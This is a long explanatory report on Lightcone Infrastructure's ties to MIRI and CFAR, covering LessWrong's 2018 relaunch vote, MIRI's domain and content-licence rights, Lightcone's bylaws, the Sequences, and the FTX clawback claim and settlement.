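# Lightcone Infrastructure's relations with MIRI, CFAR and the rationalist community

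## The organisations, their common origin and the handover of LessWrong

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence; the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on making advanced AI safe; and Lighthaven, a campus for events and residents. Lightcone came out of the rationalist community, the people and groups, many of them in Berkeley, who gathered around LessWrong and the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. How far Lightcone can act on its own depends partly on its arrangements with two older nonprofits from the same community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) owns the lesswrong.com domain, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was for years Lightcone's legal parent. The oldest of these arrangements date from the rescue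 of LessWrong in 2017 and 2018.

### The three nonprofits

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, the oldest of the organisations, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to MIRI's published history. Their aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had come to think that such a system would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, now called alignment. It took its present name in 2013. Its leaders grew pessimistic about their own research around 2020, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public and policymakers. MIRI now holds that all AI development should stop until researchers have solved alignment. Its *Team* page for 2026 lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive, Nate Soares as president and Yudkowsky among the leadership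 as co-founder.

CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, drawing on the psychology of cognitive bias and on data from its own earlier courses. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch recalls founding it between 2011 and 2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* gives more exact dates, saying that the founders filed the nonprofit's paperwork in July 2011 and that the name became public in May 2012. Until then people had called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". The name first appeared in a progress report from MIRI, so the two were close from the start. Galef was president until 2016, then Salamon took over and still held the post in May 2022, according to the *Center for Applied Rationality* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

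Lightcone is the youngest of the organisations and began as a web project inside an existing charity. Habryka formed its first team in 2017 with Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver. For four years they called themselves the LessWrong team.

### From Overcoming Bias to a fading forum

The organisations have a common origin in Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Several people wrote there about how to reach more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases, and Yudkowsky became one of the two main authors. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the blog's topics had drifted by 2009, and Yudkowsky moved to a new community blog, LessWrong. Its first content was his essays from Overcoming Bias, now called the Sequences. The lesswrong.com domain had been registered in December 2008. A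 beta version ran in February 2009, and users could post from 5 March.

The new site helped MIRI considerably, though it was never formally a MIRI publication. MIRI's history lists Yudkowsky's essays among his efforts to build up the field. According to Timelines Wiki, several of MIRI's larger donors first came into contact with the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015.

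Sources differ on when LessWrong's decline began. The EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry puts the start around 2013, when Yudkowsky was focusing mostly on fiction and Scott Alexander, the site's other star writer, had started his own blog. *A Brief History of LessWrong* places the drop in 2015 and 2016. They could both be right if the good writers left first and the traffic followed. The site also had trouble with voting. Moderators banned one user in July 2014 for mass-downvoting certain people and another in December 2015 for downvoting in retaliation, and at the end of 2016 the site temporarily disabled all downvotes.

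The fullest diagnosis from the period is *LessWrong 2.0* (Graves 2015), by a user who was then ordinary but prolific. It quotes another user, qsz, who had found only seven people with more than 100 karma (points from other users' votes) from the previous 30 days. Graves compared the site to a booster rocket that had done its job, because MIRI now had solid funding and as much publicity as it wanted, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to win support. Graves also described confusion about what belonged on the site, with effective altruism the obvious example, and said that people who were unsure where to post tended not to post at all. CFAR's stated purpose was the closest to LessWrong's, but it mostly worked alongside the site without supporting it. Graves thought CFAR was right to keep its distance from the forum's peculiarities, and noted that CFAR staff were still among the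 most frequent of the remaining early contributors.

Graves proposed either to make the site fully useful again or to close it to new posts and keep it as an archive. At that point he leaned heavily towards archiving it.

### Who ran and paid for the old site

Trike Apps, a software company run by Matt Fallshaw, hosted LessWrong and maintained its code, and MIRI gave financial support, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page. The page must date from after May 2017, because it already lists lesserwrong.com, the address of the future beta. Its table of assets and their owners gives Elo, a volunteer administrator, as the owner of the domain, although the LessWrong team later said the owner was MIRI. The table has only question marks for the code repository, the email accounts and the wiki itself. "Owner" may have meant no more than the person to ask, but an outsider would still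 have found it hard to work out who could decide anything.

In early 2016, according to Graves (2016) in *Upcoming LW Changes*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallshaw were all "on board" with restoring the site and had empowered him as an editor to reshape it. Ideally the three would have examined every change, but they were too busy and left that to him. A Trike developer still decided when a change went live. Volunteers were to do most of the work, and Graves offered them karma, or pay if they could commit a solid block of time.

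The arrangement produced little. The software was a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, and nearly every developer who tried to work on it gave up. Graves also lacked a clear mandate from the users until late 2016, when Salamon argued in a widely read post that the community needed a single place for its conversation. In the discussion that followed, somebody proposed Graves as the site's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software for a leader who has the final say, and others agreed. Arnold tells the story on LessWrong's team page, with some irony about how democratic the process was.

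### The rebuild of 2017

By his own account, Graves lacked some of the skills for the job and never quite had time to make it his priority. Early in 2017 he talked to Habryka, who had been strategic director of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Habryka later wrote that he founded the LessWrong team that year, while Graves wrote in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) that Habryka joined an existing project and then did "the lion's share of the work". The two accounts are compatible, since Graves had permission from the people in charge and Habryka supplied full-time labour and a plan.

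The team wrote a new site rather than modify the old code, and opened a closed beta at lesserwrong.com in June 2017. In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, Habryka (2017) wrote that he and Pace were working on it full-time, with Graves giving part-time "support and oversight from MIRI". Arnold did part-time web development, and Eric Rogstad and Harmanas Chopra helped with the architecture and the karma system. The first money came from outside MIRI and CFAR. Habryka reported $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Rogstad personally. CFAR let the project use its nonprofit status so that donors could deduct their gifts from tax.

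The open beta followed on 20 September. Graves promised that the site's veterans would vote on the new version afterwards. If they rejected it, LessWrong would probably become an archive. He called the vote an "escape valve" in case the whole direction was wrong.

### The vote of March 2018

Voting opened on 11 March 2018. Anyone who had at least 1,000 karma the previous September could vote, and the organisers sent each of them a link by email or private message. The cut-off date was just before the vote was announced, so that people could not collect karma in order to qualify. Voters could choose to migrate the new site to lesswrong.com or to archive the old one. Migration would go ahead unless more than half of the votes cast were against it.

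Graves (2018) explained in *Leaving beta* why the old site could not carry on as before. Long-standing users had agreed that it felt abandoned, and newcomers who arrived through a link to the Sequences would look at the recent discussions and leave. Trike was also struggling to apply security patches to the ageing code and wanted to give up the responsibility.

Most of the objections in the discussion threads concerned the software. Some users found the new site slow and too dependent on JavaScript, and missed the old list of recent posts and the red envelope that marked a new reply. One pointed out that anybody with more than 1,000 comments could no longer reach their full history, which affected the same people who had a vote. Another, on an old version of Firefox, could not log in. The developers repaired the login button, but his password reset still failed, and he feared losing his account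 on the old site before he could get into the new one. A San Francisco organiser worried about meetups, since LessWrong was still the group's main source of newcomers. Users also complained that the comment editor mangled links, and one voter asked why "migrate later" was not an option.

Outright opposition was rarer. At least one user preferred a dead, read-only LessWrong to the new design, and claimed to know others who agreed but had stopped visiting the site. Several critics voted to migrate anyway because the conversation had already moved. It helped that an independent developer had built GreaterWrong, a plainer interface to the same posts, and added a password reset during the debate.

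Of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive, according to *LW Migration Announcement*. That is 87% in favour on a turnout of 31%, so 27% of eligible users voted for the new site. The low turnout is weak evidence of discontent, because the eligible users were veterans of a forum that many veterans had left, and the vote was open for only about a week. The margin among voters was so wide that the wording of the options can hardly have decided the result.

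The switch came the next day, 22 March. Trike was to take a snapshot of the database at 6 p.m. Pacific time and pass it to the new team, and an hour later the lesswrong.com address would point to the team's server. Old links would redirect, and old karma would count towards the new totals. *Alert running final migration possible downtime* records a later clean-up that made lesswrong.com the site's primary address in place of lesserwrong.com.

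The vote gave the new site a mandate, but there is less evidence that it gave Habryka personal authority over the site. Habryka has since described the choice as one between continuing "under my management" and archiving the site. In the announcement of the vote, however, Graves credited Habryka, Arnold and Pace with the actual work and called himself something like the "senior rationalist" on the team, but did not ask anyone to confirm Habryka as head of LessWrong.

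### Whether MIRI wanted an archive

Habryka also recalls that MIRI wanted to turn LessWrong into a read-only archive until he offered to revive it. Graves's statement of March 2018 partly supports this. He wrote that before he got involved, the "original dominant plan" had been to replace the site with static pages, which would keep the Sequences online at little cost. He did not say whose plan it was, though MIRI is a natural guess because it was paying.

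The reports from 2015 and 2016 instead suggest that MIRI's leaders were open to reviving LessWrong. In 2015 Graves said that Soares and Fallshaw were willing to make changes to the site and fund them, and in 2016 he said that he had Yudkowsky's backing too. In 2017 MIRI let Graves spend part of his time on the rebuild. Even if MIRI's leaders did favour an archive, they had agreed to an attempt at revival more than a year before Habryka took up the work. The archive was probably the fallback if nobody competent came forward, which looked likely until 2017. This reading relies on Graves's account of what MIRI's leaders thought, and MIRI's published history has no entry on the handover.

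### The new name and the people in common

Activity on the forum recovered after the relaunch, and the team began planning projects beyond it. In a post dated 30 September 2021 on the EA Forum, Habryka announced that the LessWrong team was now Lightcone Infrastructure, with LessWrong as one of several projects; the new name was in use from October. He was hiring an engineer for the forum, an organiser for a planned campus in the Bay Area, and a developer for the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn use to distribute grants. CFAR remained the legal parent.

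Several people have worked for more than one of the organisations or contributed to LessWrong from outside. Graves's connection matters most for the handover, because he oversaw the rebuild while working for MIRI. An internship or a few workshops as a mentor show that people moved in the same circle, but they are little evidence of control. Salamon's role in the revival was informal.

| Person | MIRI | CFAR | LessWrong or Lightcone | Source |
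|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, 2000; in the leadership in 2026 | – | Founded LessWrong in 2009; no longer helps to run it | MIRI, LessWrong |
| Oliver Habryka | – | Workshop instructor (undated) | Head of the team since 2017 | LessWrong |
| Matthew Graves | On the staff by June 2017 | – | Editor from February 2016; later a Lightcone director | *Upcoming LW Changes*, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* |
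| Anna Salamon | Research fellow before she co-founded CFAR | Co-founder, 2011–2012; president from 2016 until at least May 2022 | Helped to start the revival in 2016 | EA Forum (CFAR), Timelines Wiki (revival) |
| Ruben Bloom | – | Mentor at a dozen workshops (undated) | On the team from 2019 | LessWrong |
| Robert Mushkatblat | Intern, 2013 | – | Technical lead of LessWrong; joined in 2022 or later | LessWrong |

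## MIRI's rights over LessWrong and the care of the Sequences

The 2018 vote put the new team in charge of LessWrong, but MIRI still holds some of the site's legal assets, including the domain and a licence to users' posts. Lightcone runs the software and servers, moderates discussions and raises the money.

### Who holds what

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong user, worked out this division in public after Habryka wrote in a thread about moderation, "This is (approximately) my forum." Habryka replied that he had been talking about moderation and that in most respects he did not think of LessWrong as something he owned. The exchange took place in November 2025 at the earliest, since Wei Dai consulted Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that month.

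The site's terms support Wei Dai's reading of the content licence. Under MIRI's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use*, in a copy archived in 2017, authors keep the rights to what they post but give MIRI a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable licence, which they cannot withdraw if they leave the site. The licence is non-exclusive, so authors may publish the same text elsewhere. It covers the normal purposes of the website, which may include archiving the site and selling or transferring it to a third party. MIRI may assign its rights to others, change the terms, delete accounts and remove posts.

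The terms come from the old site and name no operator except MIRI. A user later asked why authors must waive their "moral rights", which include the right to object to a distorted version of one's work. A member of the new team replied that the team had inherited the terms and preferred not to rewrite them, so that people who had posted at different times would all have made the same agreement. Without a lawyer's advice, the team member guessed that the waiver was there because the site sometimes displays only the start of a comment, which could make an author who opens with the best case for an opposing view seem to hold it.

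Wei Dai guessed that Lightcone owned LessWrong's code. That is probably right, although CFAR was the team's legal parent when the developers wrote much of it. Ownership matters less than usual because the code is open source, according to the site's team page.

| Asset | Holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| lesswrong.com domain | MIRI | LessWrong's team page |
| Copyright in posts | Each author | Terms of use |
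| Licence to publish posts | MIRI | Terms of use |
| Code | Probably Lightcone; open source | Wei Dai's guess; LessWrong's team page |
| Servers and database | Lightcone | Transfer from Trike in 2018 |

According to the same team page, the team has full autonomy over decisions about the website, so MIRI's ownership of the domain gives it no say in daily business. A comment there mentions an idea for a separate LessWrong board, with a seat for Yudkowsky if he wanted one. Lightcone later got a board, but Yudkowsky is not on it.

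### Lightcone's bylaws

Wei Dai also looked up the bylaws that Lightcone had filed with the State of California. They describe a sole-member nonprofit, in which one person, the member, can appoint directors and has the exclusive right to remove any of them "with or without cause". The member is Habryka. The board may have between one and three directors.

Habryka objected that Lightcone had an ordinary board of three: himself, Graves and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He had appointed the other two. Wei Dai replied that Habryka could still dismiss both and remain as the only director. Habryka then quoted a clause under which the directors serve as the members, which would have meant that the three held that power jointly.

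Wei Dai at first accepted this and corrected his post. He then checked the document again with Gemini and found that Habryka had left out the condition at the start of the sentence. The directors become members only if the existing member and any successors have died, resigned or become incapacitated, and nobody has named a replacement. Until that happens, Habryka remains the sole member.

This surprised Habryka, who had believed that he could not dismiss Graves and Kokotajlo but that they could dismiss him. He shared a guidance document he had sent them when he invited them to join. Wei Dai thought the document was technically accurate. The board could remove Habryka as chief executive, but as sole member he could then remove the board and reappoint himself. Habryka suggested that his clear statements to the two directors might have given them the power anyway, but admitted that Lightcone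 might not have followed the proper formalities.

Wei Dai proposed two remedies. Habryka could resign as member without naming a successor, which would trigger the emergency clause, or he could name all three directors as successors and then resign. Habryka preferred to amend the bylaws and add the other two directors as members. He promised to look into it that week or the next and invited Wei Dai to remind him. He did not report back in the thread, and the change remains unconfirmed.

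Habryka seems to have acted in good faith, since he publicly argued his case from the bylaws and conceded when the text contradicted him. Whatever his intentions, Lightcone's directors can advise or embarrass him but cannot permanently remove him, unless Lightcone has amended the bylaws. Graves's past at MIRI does not change this, because he sits on the board as Habryka's appointee, not as MIRI's representative.

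### Whether MIRI could replace the team

Wei Dai wondered why anyone had handed LessWrong to an organisation controlled by one person. He concluded that the structure probably made Lightcone nimbler, and that the danger of it "going rogue" was small because MIRI could find another team to run the site.

On paper, MIRI has most of what it would need to hand LessWrong to a new team. It could point the domain to a different server, as happened in 2018, and the licence to the posts expressly allows a transfer. The code is a smaller obstacle than Wei Dai supposed, since a new team could start from the published version. GreaterWrong's code, his fallback, would help less because it depends on posts that LessWrong stores.

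The database would be harder to get. Anyone can copy the public posts, but not the passwords, drafts and private messages. Trike handed over a snapshot willingly in 2018, but a team that MIRI was trying to dismiss might refuse. MIRI could demand the data on the grounds that the terms describe it as the party that collects users' personal information. Nobody has tested that argument against the organisation that has run the servers since 2018.

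MIRI would also have to find staff and money. Habryka has put LessWrong's costs at more than $1 million a year. The site had about 4.2 million users in 2025, and its moderators spend much of their time rejecting submissions written by AI. MIRI's leaders were too busy to supervise a far smaller LessWrong in 2016. Lightcone could ask authors for permission to publish the same posts at another address, since MIRI's licence is non-exclusive. A serious dispute might therefore end with two sites, one run by MIRI with the name and the old links, and one run by Lightcone with the current staff and perhaps most of the active writers.

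MIRI's rights would protect users against a drastic change such as a sale of the site to a hostile buyer, but would do little about a moderation policy they dislike. In an argument over one of Habryka's bans, a critic conceded that Habryka might ignore even airtight objections, but hoped to influence the people watching. Another participant thought Habryka would be unable to keep running LessWrong if certain stakeholders disapproved. Such pressure from writers, donors and staff is probably a stronger everyday constraint than MIRI's rights over the domain.

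MIRI's rights are more likely to matter if Lightcone runs out of money. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that he expected to shut Lightcone down if it raised less than $1.4 million, and that he would make sure LessWrong's content ended up somewhere suitable. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised. If the campaign had failed, MIRI could have used its domain and perpetual licence to keep the posts online as an archive, the option voters rejected in 2018.

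### What the Sequences teach

The Sequences are the writing MIRI would have most reason to preserve. Yudkowsky wrote about a post a day for two years, and the original series has around 700 posts. They cover cognitive biases, probability, ethics, the risks of AI, and how words and categories mislead people. The recurring idea is that a belief, like a map, is useful only so far as it matches the territory, and that people can learn to notice when they are redrawing the map to suit themselves.

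*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a 2007 essay, is a good example. It begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. Spee described how the courts took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison as evidence against her.

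Yudkowsky's objection follows from a basic rule of probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A person's current confidence in a belief must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely each result is. If seeing a piece of evidence would raise their confidence, not seeing it must lower it. Nobody can therefore expect an honest test to move their belief in a chosen direction. If a court would count both virtue and vice as proof of guilt, it learns nothing about guilt from observing either one.

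The rule also explains why someone who confidently expects a result should become only slightly more sure of their theory if it occurs, but much less sure if it doesn't. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory and thinks there is a 95% chance that an experiment will support it. If success would raise their confidence to 92%, failure must lower it to 52%, because 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90.

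### Keeping the Sequences in use

MIRI did the first large edit of the Sequences. In 2015 it published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which cut the series to about 400 posts and, according to the Alignment Forum, arranged them in six books with 26 sections. Readers could download it from MIRI's site and pay what they wanted.

Lightcone has done most of the upkeep of the Sequences since the handover. It hosts the essays and has made a selection of 50, *Highlights from the Sequences*. On its page for the selection, LessWrong calls the essays its "foundational texts" and estimates that the selection takes eight hours to read. The team has not tried to control copies. When a user asked about copyright, a team member answered that people had made various e-books of the Sequences over the years and that the aim was for people to read them in any form.

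LessWrong sends every new user a guide by private message. The guide compares the Sequences to calculus at a mathematics conference, because people will assume that you know them. It gives three ideas as examples, including Conservation of Expected Evidence. LessWrong's library page, *How can we think better on purpose?*, recommends the edited collection to all users but suggests starting with the Highlights, because the site can be intimidating. *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* still directs new readers to the Highlights.

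Some users doubt that newcomers should start with the Sequences. One complained that the site expected a "HUGE investment" before people joined in, and said they had seen newcomers voted down for not knowing enough about the group's favourite subjects. In the EA Forum discussion *What standalone LessWrong posts would you recommend to most*, a reader said that people always recommend the Sequences but that they had started elsewhere. That reader preferred John Wentworth, a later writer on AI alignment, and advised newcomers to find one author they liked and follow their curiosity over several years.

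Others would keep the Sequences and add other texts to the foundational reading. In the comments on the new user's guide, LessWrong users discussed whether to include CFAR's handbook of reasoning techniques. One commenter praised the handbook but opposed adding it, saying that most core users had not read it and seldom drew on it in conversation. By that standard, the Sequences keep their place because people already refer to them, and it is hard to add any newer text, even one from an organisation as close as CFAR.

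*A summary of every “Highlights from the Sequences” post* supports the team's approach. Its writer had moved to Berkeley several months earlier and had picked up many of the ideas from friends and colleagues, but still found plenty of new material in the essays. These are individual opinions, and they don't show how many active users have read the Sequences or think others should.

People also disagree about what the Sequences commit LessWrong to. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a May 2026 post, argues that Habryka's ban of a persistent critic contradicted the site's stated values. In another discussion, a user denied that Yudkowsky had written the Sequences to instil norms of conduct.

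### Work done together

Lightcone has also taken over other writing from people around MIRI. Arbital was an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its alignment pages. Its developers gave up in 2017, and in its last years the site loaded slowly and users could no longer log in. In February 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong, along with some of Arbital's features.

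MIRI's researchers had long published on LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said in 2021 that the site had made him more willing to post dialogues that had been private or only on Arbital. He thought LessWrong had made public discussion of AI safety more open and less polished, so MIRI could release similar material with less worry about its effect. LessWrong has also benefited from MIRI. The appeal attributes a peak in the site's traffic in 2023 largely to the launch of ChatGPT and to two pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them in *Time*.

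In 2025 Lightcone built the website and helped with the marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The site answers common questions about the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* also credits Lightcone with the site's design. Lightcone became involved partly because it had done well with the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. Its staff also tried and failed to persuade the publisher to change the book's cover, which Habryka thought was horrible.

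Habryka said that, if forced to name a number, he would give Lightcone about 7% of the credit for the book's impact and MIRI the rest. For *AI 2027* he claimed around 30% for Lightcone. Both figures are his own impressions, from a post that asked for donations, and there is no obvious way to check them. The low figure for the book is plausible, since MIRI had the authors, the argument and the publisher, and Lightcone joined for the launch.

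### The evidence on influence

The best available figures on whether any of this changed people's careers come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that used to fund Lightcone and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI. About 200 people answered the first survey and 350 the second.

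In 2020 the grantmaker asked people what had helped them enter the field or do better work in it, and weighted each answer by how much impact it expected the respondent to have. It then divided each programme's cost by the resulting points. SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers, cost the least, at $9 a point, though the estimate left out the value of the time given by volunteers, who did most of the work. LessWrong cost $46 a point, the careers service 80,000 Hours $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism with its forum $223, and CFAR $273. By this measure LessWrong was about six times as cost-effective as CFAR, its legal parent. This comparison favours forums, because their users write most of the content for free, while workshops need teachers and rooms.

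In the 2023 survey, respondents went through a long list of possible influences and picked their top four. About 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing, 40 chose the rest of LessWrong and 15 chose Lightcone's other work, compared with 125 for 80,000 Hours and 90 for university groups (all figures are rounded to the nearest five). The counts overlap because each person could choose several items. Slightly more respondents chose Yudkowsky's writing than the rest of LessWrong, which is a good reason for Lightcone to look after the Sequences. It is unclear how much credit Lightcone deserves for those 45, since many people read Yudkowsky before 2017 or somewhere else.

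Habryka also divided the 2023 counts by estimated budgets. Lightcone had 6.8 mentions per million dollars, and 80,000 Hours had 6.4. He called this an abuse of numbers, and he left out Yudkowsky's writing because he could not estimate its cost.

Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, considers the surveys good evidence that LessWrong has had a lot of influence on careers in AI safety. He is more sceptical that they could detect harm. Open Philanthropy did ask about bad effects, but the people selected to receive the survey were those for whom things had gone well, so anyone whom LessWrong had put off AI safety would probably not have been on the list. Rose also thought one could argue that the same discussions would have gone better on another platform. He thought the returns on extra money diminished perhaps three to ten times as steeply for LessWrong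 as for many other grantees, a range he called "very made-up".

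## CFAR as legal parent, the FTX claim and the separation

Lightcone had much closer legal ties to CFAR than to MIRI. Until 2024, CFAR received Lightcone's donations, employed its staff and was liable for its debts, while Habryka decided what the team did. This caused little trouble while the team mostly ran websites, but in 2022 Lightcone accepted about $4 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and took on a hotel, and CFAR was legally responsible for both.

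### One legal entity with two managements

When a user asked in late 2021 whether Lightcone was still part of CFAR, the team replied that the two were the same legal entity but "essentially different orgs". They shared no managers, only a person who filed taxes and expenses for both. In 2023 Habryka called Lightcone a fiscally sponsored project of CFAR. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives money and holds legal responsibility for a project that is not a separate charity.

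Donors to LessWrong therefore gave their money to CFAR. The user also asked how CFAR divided it between itself and Lightcone, but the team pointed to a PayPal link on LessWrong's donation page without explaining the division. Lightcone paid CFAR a fee for the sponsorship. The exact amount is unclear because Habryka included it in an $800,000 budget line for administration and miscellaneous projects. Sponsors usually take between 6% and 12% of a project's income.

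Lightcone's spending appeared in CFAR's tax filings, and by 2022 it far exceeded CFAR's own. In CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, the Lightcone project accounts for about $9.0 million of the $9.9 million spent on programmes, and workshops for most of the rest. CFAR's website has the amended version from March 2024, which CFAR prepared to describe its programmes more accurately.

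CFAR's payroll was also weighted toward Lightcone. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of charities' tax filings, lists eight "team leads" at CFAR in 2023, including Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Bloom. All eight worked for Lightcone. Together they earned about $1.7 million, while CFAR's president, Salamon, earned $23,482.

CFAR's board, made up of Salamon, Divia Eden and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was legally responsible for all this. The board had the formal power to overrule Habryka, although according to the team's page, the team had full autonomy over the website and its own internal decisions. That arrangement did not bind outsiders. Anyone with a claim against Lightcone had a claim against CFAR, and a large enough judgment could have taken the money for CFAR's workshops as well as the money for LessWrong.

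### What FTX paid

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda. He had also given away large sums, mostly through a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund. The managers of the bankrupt estate then tried to recover money, including from charities, for FTX's creditors.

The cryptocurrency news site Protos summarised the claim against CFAR in *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), drawing on court filings and reporting by *The Guardian*. CFAR received a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 more transfers totalling $2.9 million by October. The filings also describe $1 million for a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven, and a further $1.5 million grant that FTX approved in October.

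Habryka gave slightly different figures on the EA Forum, where he put the funding at around $4 million in grants plus the $1 million deposit. The two accounts agree if the deposit was one of the 14 transfers, though Protos presents it as an additional sum. Habryka said that Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money before FTX collapsed, mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley.

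CFAR could be required to return the money even though it had spent it. American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover, or claw back, certain payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy. The estate can do this if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was already insolvent and received too little in return, which is easy to show for a gift. A recipient who acted honestly may still owe the money. FTX made all its payments to CFAR within about eight months before the bankruptcy.

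Habryka thought the law treated charities unfairly. Congress gave them some protection in 1998, but only for gifts from individuals, and he wanted it to cover gifts from companies and foundations too. Another participant in the discussion replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors. Shortening the two-year period would also encourage a failing company to give its money away. The participant added that a charity had got some use out of the donation, while the victims had got nothing. That is a strong reason for charities to repay something, but it doesn't establish how much a charity should repay when the money is gone.

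### The deposit on the Rose Garden Inn

The estate and Habryka disagreed most about the hotel. According to Protos, the filings treat the $1 million as a loan that CFAR never repaid. Habryka told reporters no FTX funds went into the purchase. FTX had covered a deposit with an escrow company, a neutral party that holds money during a sale, and he said Lightcone never owned the deposit.

Habryka attributed the delay in returning the deposit to timing. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company was due to return the deposit just as FTX's staff disappeared. The escrow company tried to reach North Dimension, an FTX affiliate, at the usual address and got no answer. A few weeks later it asked Lightcone for advice, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. In 2024 Habryka believed the escrow company still had the money, and he could not understand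 why the estate hadn't collected it.

If he was right, both descriptions of the deposit were partly true, because FTX's money helped the buyer secure the sale but did not pay for the building. FTX's grants for the offices and LessWrong may also have helped indirectly, by leaving Lightcone more of its other money for the renovation. Habryka described the year of the renovation as one of "spending heavily supported by FTX". Lightcone later told donors that FTX had never given money directly for Lighthaven but had encouraged the team to expand aggressively.

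### The lawsuit and the settlement

The estate first contacted CFAR in 2023. According to Protos, the estate's filings say that CFAR ignored its messages for months and responded only after the estate asked the court in October to order disclosure. Habryka admitted that he had ignored some of the messages. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as he recalled, every one of them advised him to wait, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle claims yet and because the estate would use anything he said against him. He later thought the advice had been something of a mistake, and said that "my lawyer told me so" was generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour.

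Other charities acted faster. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had paid the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had nothing to return because it had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and remained in debt until about the third quarter. He asked his two largest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by Tallinn, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

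Before the estate sued, Lightcone offered to pay about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, or around 17.5 cents for each dollar of the grants. Habryka said the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. When asked whether CFAR had also made an offer, he declined to answer in case doing so weakened the legal protection of his talks with lawyers. The answer matters because the estate had a claim on CFAR as a whole, so Lightcone's lack of money was a good argument for a small payment only if CFAR could not pay more.

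The complaint followed in May 2024, in FTX's Delaware bankruptcy case (number 22-11068). A summons of 17 May required CFAR and Lightcone to respond. The defendants included Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the company that holds the hotel, and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a nonprofit Habryka set up in October 2022. He said the nonprofit had never done anything, and that its most substantial activity was his $50 deposit into its bank account. FTX's estate had addressed all its messages to CFAR, without distinguishing CFAR from its projects.

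The parties had settled by late 2024. In its fundraising appeal that winter, Lightcone Infrastructure said it had paid $1.7 million, about half of what it had received from FTX. The share is closer to 43% if Habryka's earlier figure of $4 million is used. The estate got more than twice what it had turned down. Lightcone also spent roughly $600,000, or another 15%, on legal fees and lost most of Habryka's working time for a year.

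Lightcone could afford this only because Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, SFF's parent organisation, provided the $1.7 million. They treated most of it as an advance on later donations. When SFF recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay half, and the other half counts towards working off $1.29 million. He set that total below $1.7 million because he thought a lower figure was fairer after the negotiations. Lightcone therefore needs $2.58 million in recommendations to work off the advance, and will receive half of that.

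The deduction was still in force in December 2025. SFF had agreed to add 25% to donations in Lightcone's campaign, but Lightcone received only 12.5%. Habryka expected the deductions to be nearly finished if the campaign met its full $3 million target. It raised about half of that, so Lightcone probably still had a good part of the advance to repay.

### Lightcone becomes its own charity

The lawsuit also delayed the separation from CFAR. Habryka had meant to run his future projects through the new nonprofit, but left it idle while the FTX claim was open. It began work in 2024, according to its tax return for that year, which is republished on Siviq, a site for American charities' filings. The nonprofit started the year with exactly $50, which confirms his story about the bank account. During the year it took in about $1.6 million and spent $818,000.

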